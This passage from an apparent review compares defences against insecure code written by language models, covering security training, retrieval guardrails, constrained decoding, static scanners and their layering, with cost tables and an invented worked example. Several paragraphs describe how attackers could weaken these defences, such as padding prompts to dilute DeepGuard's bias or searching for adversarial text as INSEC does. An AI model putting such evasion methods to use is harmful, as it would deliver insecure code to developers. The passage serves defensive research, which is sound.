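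Models can also learn insecure patterns from public code that no attacker has tampered with. In a widely used collection of open-source code, Lin and colleagues found that 684 of 841 Java examples that generate random numbers did so too predictably to be secure. The same collection could supply a model's training data or a retriever's examples. A company can delete a bad example from a retriever within minutes, but removing what a model has learned from it requires retraining.

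Attackers can probe either kind of defence in a running product by sending requests and looking at the results. If a scanner's rules are public, attackers can also test code against those rules on their own computers.

DeepGuard sets the strength of its bias from the average score of all the tokens in the prompt, so an attacker might be able to weaken the bias for the whole program by adding a long stretch of text that scores as secure. Huang and colleagues tested no attacks, so it isn't known how much text this would take.

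Against adversarial prompts, whether a defence reads the attacker's text probably matters more than whether it acts during training or afterwards. A trained model reads that text, and so does a language model that reviews code along with the surrounding comments. A static scanner or a ban on certain tokens doesn't follow instructions in the prompt.

### Cost, access and updates

| Defence | Access needed | Extra cost per request | To cover a new flaw |
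|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder, ProSec | Weights | Almost none | Collect examples and retrain |
| CoSec | Token probabilities | 1.3 to 2.3 times the generation time | Retrain the helper model |
| Constrained decoding | Control over each token | Slower tokens and repeated attempts | Write a constraint |
| CodeGuarder | Prompt only | A model call to split the request, a search and a longer prompt | Add a record |
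| Static scanner | Finished code only | A scan, plus any repairs | Write a rule |

Training-time defences require access to a model's weights. Many companies rent their models, which usually leaves them only prompts, retrieval and scanners. The need for weights also limits the evidence, because every trained defence in these comparisons ran on an open model with at most 14 billion parameters.

Inference-time defences are faster to update than training-time ones, but someone still has to notice what they miss. CodeGuarder's records covered C, C++, Java and Python. It still raised the share of secure programs in four other languages from 55% to 64%, because some advice applies to any language. However, it prevented almost none of the script-injection flaws in JavaScript. Lin and colleagues attribute this to missing records, and could fix it by adding them. Retraining a model takes hours or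 days, and a company would then have to check that the model still does everything else as well as before.

How much a defence impairs the code's function varies more between individual methods than between training-time and inference-time defences. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the average share of working programs fell from 86% to 72% with SafeCoder, but only to 83% with SVEN and 84% with constrained decoding. ProSec's models became slightly better at ordinary exercises. Self-criticism reduced the CWEval scores of both models that Patir and colleagues tested by at least 20 points.

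### The cases for training, guardrails and layering

Training's main advantage is that it applies to every request. Developers don't have to remember to ask for secure code, and an attacker can't delete the defence from the prompt. It also adds almost no delay, which matters for code completion. But training only makes secure code more likely, without guaranteeing that any single program is secure. Adversarial text changes the same likelihoods, and a search like INSEC's can keep trying different text until it finds some that makes insecure code more likely again.

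Guardrails can check the program a model wrote, whatever led the model to write it. A company can add them to any model and block code that fails. Their main weakness is that they miss flaws they have no way to recognise. If a program lacks a check specific to its application, a guardrail with no rule for that check will never catch the omission.

Training a model to write safer code would leave a scanner less insecure code to catch, but how much it helps to combine the two defences depends on whether they miss different flaws. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 40 of them insecure. A scanner detects the flaw in 32 of these, so 8 get through. The company then trains the model, using the same scanner to judge its code, and the training removes three quarters of the flaws that the scanner detects and none of the others. The model now writes only 16 insecure programs, but the scanner catches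 8 of them and the same 8 as before get through.

| | Insecure programs written | Caught by the scanner | Delivered to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Training and the same scanner | 16 | 8 | 8 |

In this invented example, training saves 24 repairs but doesn't make the delivered code any safer. The same could happen in practice, because ProSec and PurpCode were both trained using a static analyser's results. A company that runs the same analyser on their output will probably find fewer problems than it would with a model without this training, but a lower count doesn't prove the code is secure.

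The two layers would complement each other better if they relied on different evidence. For example, a company could train the model with exploit tests, as SecureVibe does, and scan its output with static rules. Patir and colleagues recommend giving agents exploit test results while they work, so that they can repair a flaw without breaking the program, though the agents in their own experiments received no such feedback. Each layer can break working code or raise false alarms, and these problems may add up. Nobody has measured whether a security-trained model with a guardrail produces more working, secure programs under attack than either defence alone.
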